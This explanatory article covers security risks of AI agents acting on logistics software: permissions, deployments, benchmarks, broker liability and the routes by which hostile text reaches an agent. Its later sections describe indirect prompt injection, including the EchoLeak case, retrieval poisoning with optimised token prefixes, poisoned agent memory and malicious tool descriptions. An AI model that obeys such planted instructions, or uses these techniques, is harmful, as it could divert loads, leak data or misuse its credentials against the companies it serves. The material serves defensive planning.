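# AI agents that act on logistics software: security risks and the permissions that limit them

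## What logistics agents do and which software they act on

Moving goods takes a lot of clerical work, such as finding a carrier (the company that runs the truck, ship or aircraft), agreeing on a price, booking a slot at the loading dock, tracking the shipment and paying the bill. Nearly all of this work consists of reading messages and changing records in software, and logistics companies now give much of it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing and running software actions, without a person directing each step.

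An agent that misunderstands a dispatcher, or that an outsider has misled, can send a loaded truck to the wrong address, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. How much damage the agent can do depends mostly on what its account is allowed to do in the company's software and on whether a person reviews its actions before they take effect.

### The agent's loop

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to connect it to other software. The program first gives the model the task, the context (such as the order and the customer's standing instructions) and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent can call in other software, such as "book carrier" or "change destination". The model chooses a tool and writes its name and the values to use. The program makes that call and adds the result to the model's earlier input, and the model chooses again. *SupChain-Bench*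 (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) uses a common version of this loop, ReAct, in which the model alternates written reasoning with tool calls until it gives a final answer or reaches a fixed limit on steps.

C.H. Robinson (2026), a large American freight broker, gives a small working example in slides from May of that year. A shipment that shares a trailer with other customers' goods has no pickup confirmation in the system. The agent asks the carrier whether it collected the shipment the day before. It interprets the answer (collected at 12:03, goods not ready, or something else) and works out the next step, which leads to either tracking information in the system or a case for an employee. The carrier's answer enters the model's text in the same way as the company's own instructions. The company can block the model's calls to other software in the program that sends them, provided the model has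 no other route to the booking system.

Several agents share larger jobs. Salivio (2026), in *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs*, reported that a single shipping task at the company can take more than a dozen. To price a shipment out of Shanghai, one agent works out which of two ports the shipper means, while another checks the terminals' websites daily and watches emails for notices of changed fees. If the second agent picks up a wrong fee, a different agent could send a quote based on it.

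### The systems an agent acts on

Companies manage freight mainly in a transport management system, where they plan loads, book carriers, track deliveries and pay freight bills. A warehouse management system records where stock is and how much there is, and issues the jobs of receiving, picking, packing and loading. Purchasing software stores suppliers, prices and orders, and sending an order usually commits the company to pay. Vehicle tracking and dispatch software collects positions from trucks and vans and sends drivers their stops and routes. Maintenance records list each vehicle's inspections, defects and repairs, and fleet managers rely on them to decide whether the vehicle may go out.

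Companies connect these systems, so a change in one sets off work in another. Guan and colleagues built a simulated database modelled on online retail, in which a customer's order leads to one or more fulfilment orders, and each of those leads to warehouse orders for picking, packing and dispatch. In a live system linked this way, an agent allowed to cancel only customers' orders could still stop work in a warehouse.

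### How software decides what an account may do

Developers wrote much of this software before agents existed, and it handles calls from people, scripts and models in the same way. Each caller has an identity, the account under which the software records its actions. A credential, such as a password, a key or a temporary token, proves that the caller may use that identity. Permissions are the rules attached to the identity. One account may read shipments, another may also change a destination, and a few may release a payment. The software checks the credential and carries out any call the permissions allow, without checking the reason for it. If a company connects an agent with a planner's credential, the agent can do everything the planner can, including actions its task doesn't require, and the log will record its actions under the planner's name.

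Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. An agent with a planner's credential is a confused deputy if it changes a shipment's destination on instructions in a stranger's email, since the stranger could not have made the change directly. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its present task needs.

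### Suggesting, acting after approval, acting alone

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only makes suggestions. It ranks carriers or drafts a booking, and an employee makes the booking under their own account, so the agent needs only read permission.

An agent that acts after approval prepares a complete tool call, which waits at an approval gate until a named person accepts or rejects it. Approved calls run with a credential that can change records, so the protection depends on which calls the gate covers and how carefully that person reviews them.

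When the agent acts alone, the call goes through immediately, subject to the agent's permissions and any automatic rules. The main argument for this is speed. Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, list outdated route recommendations and missed delivery windows among the consequences of late information. A reroute that waits an hour for approval causes the same problems. A company can require approval for some actions and not others. For example, the same agent might look up a shipment alone but wait for approval before changing the destination.

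Industry terms blur these differences. "Human in the loop" can mean a dispatcher who approves every booking or an account manager who reviews the results once a month. "Management by exception" generally means that the agent acts alone unless a case is flagged for a person, and a fraudulent booking that looks routine may never be flagged.

### What companies run in late 2026

C.H. Robinson, which manages 37 million shipments a year, has published a good deal about its agents. In August 2025 C.H. Robinson (2025) launched what it calls the Always-on Logistics Planner, with dozens of agents for shipment tracking, documents and invoice audits, built on its own transport management system. By March 2026 C.H. Robinson (2026) counted hundreds of agents and listed pricing, orders, dock appointments, matching loads with carriers, securing capacity and invoicing among their tasks. The May slides set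 out three of these tasks in steps:

| Task | What the agent does | What employees do | Time the company claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price quote | Takes a customer's emailed request, runs the pricing engine and emails a price back | Set the pricing strategy beforehand; give feedback afterwards | 32 seconds |
| New order | Interprets a customer's email and enters the order in the system | Set up and maintain the order-creation models | 90 seconds |
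| Dock appointment | Picks and requests a time; once it is set, the load goes on the board where carriers find work | Create and maintain an automation model for each location | 1 minute |

In these examples, employees work on the agent's settings before it acts or on its results afterwards, but no one intervenes between the customer's email and the agent's action. C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, said at a conference in June that an agent now answers every customer's quote request, in 31 seconds. Employees had answered about 60% of requests and took up to 20 minutes, according to Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026).

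C.H. Robinson (2026) also made its largest claim in June, announcing that its technology was "autonomously handling 92% of 4PL shipments", from the creation of the order through the offer to carriers, routing, delivery, exceptions and carrier payment. In 4PL, or fourth-party logistics, an outside company runs a customer's whole shipping operation. The figure covers only the 4PL customers of one division, Managed Solutions, and FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson's next AI step* described the spread of the same tools to the traditional brokerage as still to come. C.H. Robinson's release does not define "autonomously", so a shipment on which an employee corrected one step might or might not count.

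The company has discussed human approval only in general terms. Fortune (2026) quoted Bozeman in July as saying that "we will never get away from the human in the loop". In September, Bozeman (2026) assigned repetitive operational tasks to AI and judgment and customer relationships to people in *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*. Both statements are consistent with the 92% figure if the people in the loop set strategies and handle exceptions. A customer couldn't learn from either statement whether a carrier payment above a certain sum needs a person's approval.

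In the autumn C.H. Robinson extended its agents to ocean freight, air freight and customs. Salivio reports the company's figures, which are more than 80,000 quotes for over 3,600 customers and a 23% cut in time spent on customs processing. Each quote takes two to three minutes, whereas an ocean quote used to take two to three days. Booking is only partly automatic so far. A customer's suppliers usually send the booking requests, and one customer may have 50 suppliers, so about ten years of digital forms and data links had automated only some 5% of requests. Agents now take in these requests, but the chief technology officer, Mike Neill, conceded there was "more work to do automating all the steps for booking". In customs, agents sort more than four dozen types of document, extract the data and check for missing items, while human brokers concentrate on validation and compliance.

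All of these numbers come from the company, and some are easy to over-interpret. For instance, the March announcement compared truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026 and reported that on-time pickups were 7% better on average where AI had handled the order and the appointment. This association doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because simple, regular shipments may be both easier to automate and easier to collect on time.

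Delhivery, an Indian logistics company, launched its TransportOne platform in January 2026 as an "autonomous" transport management system. Its agents negotiate rates, plan shipments and reconcile invoices, and TimesTech's *TransportOne by Delhivery Launches Autonomous TMS to Automate Logistics Via AI Agents* reported that customers need only "manage by exception". In September the company presented six named agents for planning, procurement, coordination, invoice auditing, customer support and business analysis. One of them, Nayan, deals with transporters, drivers and recipients. Teams "retain oversight" and step in when a case calls for judgment, according to Indian Transport & Logistics' *TransportOne by Delhivery launches six AI agents for logistics* (2026). That wording leaves open whether a rate negotiated by an agent binds the customer before an employee sees it. The company expects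 savings of 5–8% of freight spending and 20–40% of detention charges (fees for keeping a truck waiting), but has not presented these figures as measured results.

Cartage, a freight technology company, uses the strongest language, selling WILSON as an autonomous logistics employee. *Autonomous AI employee takes logistics role* (Sandle, 2026) describes WILSON as a system for managing freight in the packaging industry and counts it among products meant to carry out operational tasks independently rather than assist workers. Calling WILSON an employee doesn't specify its tools, so a buyer would still need to learn from Cartage which records it can change and which changes require approval.

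Journal of Commerce (2025) reported that project44 and FourKites, which sell shipment-tracking software, had also built sets of agents, and that WiseTech Global, whose software many freight forwarders use, was building its own. FedEx's *Agentic AI* lists rerouting as something agents can do but does not report agents doing it. The C.H. Robinson and Delhivery announcements concern freight and its paperwork, and neither company describes an agent that orders spare parts or edits maintenance records. There is less experience with those actions, so the case for particular limits on them has to rest on what the software permits.

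### How well models follow a logistics procedure

None of these announcements includes an error rate. SupChain-Bench, which Guan and colleagues published in February 2026, at least measures how reliably models carry out a logistics task. It includes a 435-question exam on supply-chain work. Eighteen of the 19 models answered between 56% and 69% of the questions correctly unaided, and between 77% and 84% when given the relevant document.

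The other part tests tool calls on the simulated order database. For example, a model might be asked what happened to a certain order. Experts wrote the procedure for answering this: use the order number to find every related fulfilment and warehouse order, check the status of each, and fetch the reason and error code for any cancelled ones. Easy questions need fewer than 15 steps, and the hardest need more than 25, with up to seven different tools. The researchers ran the procedure with a script and compared its results with what each model retrieved.

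No model reached 50% without the written procedure. With it, GPT-5 rose from 36% to 85%, and the small GPT-5-nano from 26% to 85%. Most others gained much less. Claude 4 Opus rose from 27% to 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11% to 38%, while GPT-4o and one other model got slightly worse. The models differed most on the hardest questions, where the procedure raised GPT-5 from 14% to 89% and left Claude 4 Sonnet at 29%.

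Many models stopped partway through the procedure. Others retrieved the right records but then introduced errors by dropping a cancellation reason or replacing an abnormal status with a valid, ordinary one. These errors are worse for a dispatcher than stopping early, because the answer looks complete. Guan and colleagues also tried running the loop five times in parallel, without the written procedure, and taking a majority vote on the final answers. This brought Claude 4 Opus to 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72%, so much of the weakness came from how the researchers had set up the models.

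The SupChain-Bench scores are already old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and GPT-4o in May 2024, and a company choosing a model in December 2026 would use none of those tested. The percentages should not be taken as current failure rates, though the gain from a written procedure is easy to check on a newer model. The benchmark also includes no attacker, and its tools only look up records; they cannot book a carrier, cancel an order or pay a bill.

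## Listing the agent's actions and the harm each could do

Before a company gives an agent permissions, it needs a list of everything the agent could change and an estimate of the harm each change could do. Suppose a road carrier has 200 trucks and passes any freight they can't carry to outside carriers, which it may do because it is federally registered as a broker (a company that arranges transport by others). Its agent reads 300 outside messages a day, from customers, carriers, suppliers and strangers. On an average day the agent makes 20 carrier bookings, 15 parts orders, 40 reroutes and 60 edits to maintenance records, and no one approves any of them beforehand.

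An employee who spent two minutes checking each of those 135 actions would need four and a half hours a day, which is an understandable reason for a company to drop the check. But the employee also did some useful things without being asked.

### What goes when nobody approves each action

An agent that misreads a supplier's notice can repeat the mistake on every order the notice affects, at any hour, whereas a dispatcher would probably get one order wrong before a colleague pointed it out. If the hypothetical carrier's agent picked up a wrong rule on a Friday evening and kept working at its usual rate, it would have taken 270 actions by Sunday evening. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, describes a similar scenario in manufacturing, where an agent reads duplicated demand data as real demand and keeps buying. The manufacturer then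 has to store the surplus, write it down or argue with suppliers about cancelling.

Employees also catch errors that no procedure mentions. A planner might notice that a load of medicines is going to a furniture warehouse, or that a carrier who always telephones has suddenly sent an email. Because planners do this in passing, a company that automates the job from its written procedure will unknowingly leave these checks out. The models in SupChain-Bench depended heavily on their written procedure, so an agent may not make the missing checks on its own.

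Bookings and orders are also promises to outside businesses. Once the agent confirms a booking, the outside carrier turns down other work and sends a driver. When the agent orders a part, the supplier packs and ships it. Neither can tell that nobody at the hypothetical carrier has seen the booking or order, and both will expect payment if the company backs out.

Finally, people and programs act on the records an agent changes. If the agent marks a truck as repaired when it hasn't been, the route planner sees the truck listed as available and has no reason to inspect it.

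For each action, the company should work out who relies on it, what the worst plausible result is, how soon someone would notice, and whether the company could undo it. The worst plausible result is the worst that could follow from one tool call with values the software accepts. At this stage, it doesn't matter whether the cause is an honest mistake or an outsider's message.

### Booking a carrier

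The customer who owns the goods, the receiver waiting for them and the outside carrier that has committed a truck all rely on the booking. Most bad bookings only waste money. Foley & Lardner describe an agent that mistakes a data lag for a late shipment and pays for air freight, but the original goods arrive on time. The worst plausible bookings are with a thief or with an unsafe carrier, whose truck may crash.

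Thieves already make good money using false carrier identities. *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging*, an FBI public notice from April 2026, describes their method. They usually start with an email that appears to come from a broker and links to a supposed contract or complaint about poor service. The link opens an imitation website, where the victim downloads software that gives the thieves control of the company's computer. The thieves then use the stolen accounts to post fake loads, sometimes tens of thousands, on load boards (online marketplaces where brokers offer freight). Genuine carriers that reply receive the same kind of link and lose control of their systems too.

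The thieves can now bid on real loads in the name of a real carrier. They change that carrier's contact details with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck safety regulator, and update its insurance information so that it can accept loads it would previously have turned down. After winning a load, they pass it to another driver with altered shipping documents and a new destination. That driver may know little about the scheme. Accomplices transfer the goods to their own trucks and sell them. Sometimes the thieves also demand a ransom from the broker for the load's location.

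The FBI puts losses from cargo theft in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. Confirmed thefts rose by 18% and the average value of a theft by 36%, to $273,990, so most of the increase came from thieves choosing more valuable loads. The total seems to cover all kinds of cargo theft, and the FBI doesn't give a separate figure for thefts that began with a hacked account. In October, *Cargo theft has a new playbook* (Abbott, 2026) also reported that organised thieves increasingly prefer using false identities and diverting loads to breaking in.

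The FBI describes attacks on people and their accounts, not on AI agents, but a booking made by an agent is as useful to thieves as one made by a clerk. The altered federal record is a particular problem for automated checks. An agent could correctly look up the carrier, find valid insurance and send a confirmation to the listed address, and still be corresponding with the thief. The FBI advises verifying shipments and pickups through a second channel before releasing any load.

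Such a theft may take days to discover. According to the FBI, a carrier may not realise that thieves have stolen its identity until brokers call about missing loads. The hypothetical carrier would probably find out when its customer asked where the goods were. It could cancel the booking at little cost until the truck arrived for pickup, but after that it would be trying to recover stolen goods.

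### Ordering parts

The carrier's workshop relies on parts orders, and so do the planners who expect a truck back on a certain day. An agent can do harm by ordering too many parts, the wrong parts, or too few. In another of Foley & Lardner's scenarios, an agent trying to free up cash cuts the safety stock based on outdated supplier data, and production stops when demand arrives. For the hypothetical carrier, the equivalent would be trucks out of service until brake parts arrive.

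The worst plausible result of letting an agent order parts is probably payment to a false supplier, or a large order that the real supplier won't take back. A mechanic will notice a part that doesn't fit as soon as it arrives, but a surplus may go unnoticed until someone reads the invoice or counts the stock. The company can usually cancel an order before it ships. After that, it needs the supplier's agreement and may have to pay for the return. Money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. These losses can be large, but they are mostly financial, and the company can limit them in advance, for example by capping the value of an order.

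### Rerouting a vehicle

Dispatch software may use the same tool to change a truck's route and to change its delivery address. An agent that changes the route might send the truck around a traffic jam or reorder its stops, and the goods still reach the right customer. Most of the hypothetical carrier's 40 daily reroutes would be of this kind, and a bad one would usually waste fuel and driving hours and make the truck miss a delivery slot. If the agent changes the address, the carrier can lose the whole load, and the FBI describes changing the address as one of the steps thieves use to steal goods.

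Changing a route can still do serious damage if the agent lacks a relevant fact. Foley & Lardner imagine an agent that reroutes a temperature-sensitive shipment to avoid a predicted bottleneck, but the new route exposes the goods to extreme temperatures that ruin them, and the company may be liable for a defective product. An agent could also send a truck toward a bridge that is too low, or send dangerous goods down a road closed to them, if its map data omitted the restriction.

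The driver is the first to rely on the new instructions, followed by the receiver and any customers further along the route. Drivers are also the most likely to catch an error early, since one who has made the same delivery for two years will question a new address within minutes. A driver who is new to the customer probably won't, especially if the company expects drivers to follow the app. The receiver then reports the missing delivery once the delivery time passes. A dispatcher can reverse a reroute with one message until the driver unloads, but any heat damage to the cargo is permanent.

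### Editing a maintenance record

Federal law gives vehicle maintenance records a formal role in deciding whether a truck may go out. Under Part 396 of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations, a carrier must record the date and nature of every inspection, repair and maintenance job on any vehicle it controls for 30 days or more. It must keep these records for a year, and for six months after the vehicle leaves its control.

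Part 396 also requires a driver who finds a defect that could affect safety or cause a breakdown to report it in writing at the end of the day's work. Before the truck runs again, the carrier must repair any defect likely to affect its safe operation. The carrier, or someone acting for it, must also certify on the report that it has repaired the defect or that no repair is necessary. The next driver reviews the report and signs to acknowledge the certification. The carrier keeps both the report and the certification for three months.

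A certification states the condition of a truck, but an agent can't inspect the brakes. It can only pass on what a mechanic has written or infer from other records that somebody did the work. A tool called "edit maintenance record" might let the agent correct a misspelled component and also close a reported brake defect. The 60 daily edits would then range from minor corrections to decisions that a truck is safe to drive.

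In the worst plausible case, the agent marks a dangerous defect as repaired, the truck goes out and people die. The next driver must also be satisfied that the truck is safe, but a walk around it won't reveal every fault in the brakes or steering. If the driver misses the fault, the false entry could go unnoticed until the next workshop inspection, a breakdown or a crash. The company can easily restore the entry if the software keeps earlier versions. Otherwise, it may be unable to tell which of several thousand edits were wrong, and would have to inspect trucks to find out.

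*Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents handle records of this kind. The researchers generated artificial logs for simulated fleets of 210 vehicles, with one repair per vehicle, and corrupted most of the records with six types of error found in a real company's log. An agent received one record at a time and had to accept it, reject it or correct a single field. It could consult the list of vehicles, a catalogue of valid repairs and daily odometer readings, but it received no examples of errors. Of the six models tested, GPT-5 did best overall.

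| State of the record | Right response | Range across six models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Accept | 93–99% | 99% |
| Vehicle not in the fleet | Reject | 95–100% | 99% |
| Test entry, not a repair | Reject | 56–100% | 100% |
| Missing value | Fill it in | 1–100% | 100% |
| Invalid value, such as a typing error | Correct it | 21–86% | 84% |
| Wrong kind of vehicle identifier | Replace with the licence plate | 0–28% | 28% |
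| Wrong end date for the repair | Correct the date | 0% | 0% |

The agents did well when the error was visible in the record itself or a simple lookup exposed it, but badly when they had to connect the record with other evidence. No model ever corrected a wrong end date, which required noticing that the odometer was already rising while the truck was supposedly still in the workshop. The identifier errors gave a correct serial number or device name in place of the licence plate, yet GPT-5 fixed barely a quarter of them. In a live system, a program that searched by plate would miss the repairs recorded this way.

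The researchers moved the end dates later, which makes a truck look unavailable when it is already on the road. They didn't test dates that were too early, which would be more dangerous because the company might send out a truck that was still under repair. They sensibly propose using ordinary rules to check dates and vehicle identities before and after the model suggests a correction.

Agents can also damage correct records. GPT-5 chose the wrong action for 0.7% of the records without errors, and the two weakest models did so for 7.3%. If the hypothetical carrier's agent reviewed 60 correct records a day, it would wrongly change or reject about one every two and a half days at GPT-5's rate and more than four a day at the weakest models' rate. These figures are only illustrative, because Dimidov and colleagues used artificial data with equal numbers of each error, tested models that are now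 more than a year old, and included no attacker. Their purpose was also to prepare data for predicting failures, not to certify trucks. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is which kind of error the models missed, and a company can test a current model for that on its own past records.

### Who pays when the agent chooses badly

If the hypothetical carrier's agent books an unsafe outside carrier and someone is injured, the hypothetical carrier may have to defend that choice in a state court. Until May 2026, a broker in some parts of the United States could have such a case dismissed by arguing that federal law barred it. The US Supreme Court ended that defence in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026).

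The case concerned a 1994 law that stops states from regulating the prices, routes and services of brokers and carriers but preserves their authority over motor vehicle safety. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules freight brokers can be held liable* (2026) explains that the justices unanimously held that states may allow claims of careless carrier selection because such claims concern vehicle safety. The broker had chosen a carrier that had a "conditional" safety rating and that regulators had cited for failings in driver qualification, working hours and maintenance. Outsiders may therefore one day examine a carrier's maintenance history too, so an agent that edits that history could be altering evidence.

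The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the broker had been careless. It also didn't define reasonable care, which each state will define for itself. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, thought that brokers who act reasonably and pick reputable carriers should face little exposure, but warned that even a successful defence may be expensive. DLA Piper expects systematic, documented vetting to work as a defence. An agent could help by running the same checks on every booking and saving the results.

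Two months later a Dallas County jury found C.H. Robinson, a carrier it had hired and the carrier's driver negligent in a fatal crash and awarded $604 million, according to Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case*. In March 2021 a truck belonging to the carrier, Lupus Superior, had run into stopped traffic in Mississippi, killing three people and injuring two. Reports conflict on how the jury divided the blame. Overdrive and Lockridge (2026), in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*, report that C.H. Robinson received the largest share, whereas Shrake (2026), in *Dallas County Jury Returns $604M Verdict in Fatal Mississippi Trucking Accident*, gives 45% of the negligence to the driver, 32% to Lupus Superior and 23% to C.H. Robinson.

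C.H. Robinson denies negligence and said in July that it would appeal after the court entered final judgment, Transport Topics reported in *C.H. Robinson vows appeal of $604 million verdict*. A Dallas County judge has since confirmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. An appeals court could still reduce the award or overturn the verdict. None of these reports suggests that an AI agent chose the carrier, but the arguments at trial are directly relevant to what a company should tell its agent to check.

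Lupus Superior held a "Satisfactory" rating from the FMCSA and had already carried nearly 270 loads for C.H. Robinson's customers. An agent told to book any carrier with that rating and a good delivery history would have booked it. The plaintiffs pointed to safety alerts going back more than a year. One of their influential arguments, according to FleetOwner's *C.H. Robinson loses in $604 million nuclear verdict*, was that C.H. Robinson did not consult carriers' scores in the FMCSA's Safety Measurement System. The brokers' trade association objects that the jury saw data on the carrier that brokers can't get. It also notes that more than 90% of authorised carriers have no FMCSA rating at all, so an agent that required a rating would have few carriers to choose from.

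The plaintiffs' lawyers, Arnold & Itkin, also maintain in *$604 Million Verdict Won in Fatal Truck Accident* that the driver told both companies hours before the crash that he was too sick to keep driving, and that C.H. Robinson did not reschedule the delivery. The hypothetical carrier's agent reads 300 messages a day, and one of them might be from a driver in that condition. If the agent recorded it as a routine delay and confirmed the original slot, the company's own system would contain a written warning and an automatic reply telling the driver to carry on.

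Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) explains that brokers need to oversee carriers properly but can become liable if they control the carriers' operations. An agent that sends detailed route instructions to another company's driver may produce evidence of such control, so a company should decide whether to limit the reroute tool to its own 200 trucks.

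The hypothetical carrier can't assume that its customers will share the cost. FreightWaves' *Shipper liability takes another Texas setback; CHRW plays offense* reports that Texas courts have twice refused to hold a shipper (the company whose goods are moving) liable for a driver's actions when the shipper had not hired the carrier directly. But DLA Piper sees some risk for shippers that take direct control of choosing carriers.

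The company that sold the agent is also unlikely to pay much. Foley & Lardner report that standard contracts limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid, often a year's subscription, and exclude consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a failure. Idle trucks, surplus stock and unnecessary air freight may all be excluded. If the hypothetical carrier pays $60,000 a year for its agent, a cap of one year's fees would cover less than a quarter of the loss from an average cargo theft, even if the contract allowed a claim for stolen cargo.

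The carrier would also have to prove what went wrong. A bad booking might come from the model, the data, the carrier's own settings or a lack of human oversight, and a different party could be responsible in each case. Foley & Lardner recommend negotiating higher liability caps and requiring the vendor to provide logs of the agent's decisions. They describe contracts in general terms and cite no survey, so a carrier has to read its own contract. Unless that contract is unusual, the carrier should plan as if it will bear the losses itself.

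### Ranking the actions

The agent's actions should be ranked first by whether they could injure someone, and then by whether someone would notice an error while the company could still undo it. Ranking them by the money involved would put a parts order above a maintenance edit, which costs nothing to make but could lead to an injury. A carrier booking can be cancelled in the software, but the company may not discover a theft until the thief has gone. Bad reroutes are more likely to be caught in time, as long as drivers feel free to question them.

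Within each action, a small number of calls could do most of the harm, such as those that close a safety defect, book an unfamiliar carrier, change a delivery address or pay a new supplier. These calls are the natural candidates for a person's approval. The table ranks the four actions for the hypothetical carrier from most to least serious. The times are estimates, and a real company should replace them with its own.

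| Action and daily number | Worst plausible harm | Likely time to notice | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance-record edit (60) | A truck with a dangerous defect goes out marked as repaired, and people die | Days to months, at the next inspection, breakdown or crash | The entry, if the software keeps earlier versions; never a crash |
| Carrier booking (20) | An unsafe carrier causes a fatal crash, or a thief collects the load | Hours to days, often only when the delivery fails to arrive | Yes, until pickup; rarely afterwards |
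| Reroute (40) | The driver delivers the load to a thief, or heat ruins the goods | Minutes if the driver questions it; otherwise hours, when the delivery is late | Yes, until the driver unloads or the goods spoil |
| Parts order (15) | The company pays a false supplier, or trucks stand idle without parts | Days to weeks, at delivery, invoice or stock count | Usually before shipping; later at a cost, and seldom after paying a fraudster |

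## Finding where hostile instructions can reach the agent

The hypothetical carrier's agent has an account in the dispatch software and reads 300 outside messages a day. If one of those messages can get the agent to change a delivery address, a thief can use the agent's permissions to steal a load without having a password. Before deciding what to restrict, the carrier needs to know every route by which an outsider's text can reach the model.

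### How an email becomes a tool call

Suppose a planner asks the agent to confirm the next day's delivery appointments. As the agent looks up emails and records, the program adds their text to the input that already holds the company's instructions and the planner's request. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a demonstration from the security company Akamai, describes the combined input as a flat sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The model works out its next step from the whole sequence.

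A language model may act on a sentence in an email as if the planner had written it. A database can store whatever a customer types in the name field without running it as a command, but a language model has no equivalent barrier. The program can label an email as outside text, and developers train models to give such text less authority. However, the model processes the label as part of its input, so the label can't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the email.

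If the agent follows a hostile instruction, the resulting tool call carries the agent's valid credential, so the dispatch software changes the record and logs an ordinary change by an authorised account. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions arrive through a document, message or tool rather than through the conversation with the user. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that the attack may not require the user to type anything. For example, an agent that checks the inbox every five minutes will find the message without being asked.

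In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The attacker sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with genuine documents, follow the instructions in it and put confidential data into a web address that the browser loaded automatically. The employee didn't have to do anything with the email, as Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak could only leak information, but a similar email to an agent with a "change destination" tool could redirect a truck.

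### Tracing the entry points

Untrusted text is anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written or altered. The inbox is the obvious source, but a company will miss others if it lists them from memory. It is safer to start from the model's input and work backwards, because text that never enters the input can't influence the model:

1. Record the complete input for several days of normal work, including tool descriptions, search results and saved notes.
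2. For each piece of text, find out who could have written or changed it, and follow it back through every copy. A comment in the transport management system is untrusted text if an employee pasted it from a carrier's email.
3. List the tools the agent can call after reading the text, including at later steps of the same task.
4. Find out where the agent saves the text and which other tasks or agents read it afterwards.
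5. Send a test message through each route with a unique, harmless word in it, then search later inputs for that word. It may turn up in places nobody expected.

For the hypothetical carrier, the results might look like this:

| Entry point | Who could write the text | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address, or a thief using a real carrier's account | A booking with a thief, or changed contact details |
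| Rate confirmations (the agreed price and terms for a load) | The other company, or someone posing as it | Payment to a false account, or terms nobody agreed to |
| Bills of lading (shipping documents that list the goods and destination) | The shipper, warehouse staff, or anyone who handles the paper before scanning | A changed destination |
| Load-board posts | Any account holder, including a thief with a stolen account | A booking steered by the comments field |
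| Driver messages | The driver, or anyone with the driver's phone or login | A reroute, or a defect closed as repaired |
| Supplier catalogues | The supplier, or any seller on a shared marketplace | An order for the wrong part or an excessive quantity |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer, or whoever controls its updates | Any action, since the agent reads them on every task |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose message the agent has summarised before | A false standing rule that affects later tasks |
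| Messages from other agents | Anyone whose text those agents have read | A request that looks internal |

None of the experiments described below used a rate confirmation, bill of lading, load-board post or driver message. This section includes them only because their text reaches the model the same way an email does.

The last three rows are the easiest to overlook. A tool's description briefly explains, in ordinary language, what the tool does and when to use it. If the carrier installs a free connector to its vehicle tracking system, the descriptions written by the connector's developer become part of the agent's input, and an update could change them overnight. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security company ESET had identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. The carrier should read the descriptions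 before installing a connector and again before accepting each update.

Hostile instructions can also persist in an agent's memory, because many agents save notes between tasks. After reading a fraudulent email, an agent might note that a customer now takes deliveries at a different warehouse. Three weeks later it could send a truck there, and an employee who checked that day's emails would find nothing wrong. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four successful research attacks on agents within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory.

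When several agents work together, it can be hard to tell where a piece of text came from. For example, one agent reads a customer's emails and writes a summary, and a second agent uses the summary to update the route. The second agent never sees the emails, but its input still contains what an outsider wrote, reworded by the first agent. If any agent in the chain has read untrusted text, the company should treat everything that agent passes on as untrusted too.

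### Getting one hostile document noticed among thousands

When an agent has a large archive, search software selects the few documents that the model reads. The software converts the question and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the documents that match the question best. A hostile email among 100,000 genuine ones can therefore still reach the model if it is one of the best matches.

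Chang and colleagues tested 11 standard document collections, one of them with 8.8 million documents, and found that ordinary hostile text never came up in response to natural questions. They then put a short string of computer-selected text in front of the hostile instructions. Their program generated random strings, kept those that best matched the expected question, generated more like them and repeated the process. As few as ten tokens were enough to bring the document into the top results nearly every time, across eight embedding models. The researchers didn't need to see the other documents, and the cost was as little as $0.21 per question.

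They also tested a complete attack on a group of agents running GPT-4o. When the user asked for a summary of a subject that many genuine emails covered, a single hostile email got the agents to run a program that stole login keys in about 80% of trials. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so that figure is a poor guide to current models. The retrieval result is more likely to hold because it depends on the search software, not the model that reads the results.

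The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask. This may not be hard in freight, since dispatchers ask the same things every day, such as which dock a customer uses or how long a driver may wait before charging for the time. Chang and colleagues didn't test a freight archive, but a company shouldn't rely on the size of its archive for protection.

### Injected instructions

An outsider can get a truck sent to the wrong address by hiding an instruction in a message, by putting a false address where the agent expects a real one, or by persuading the agent to change the address. A defence against one method may do nothing to stop the others.

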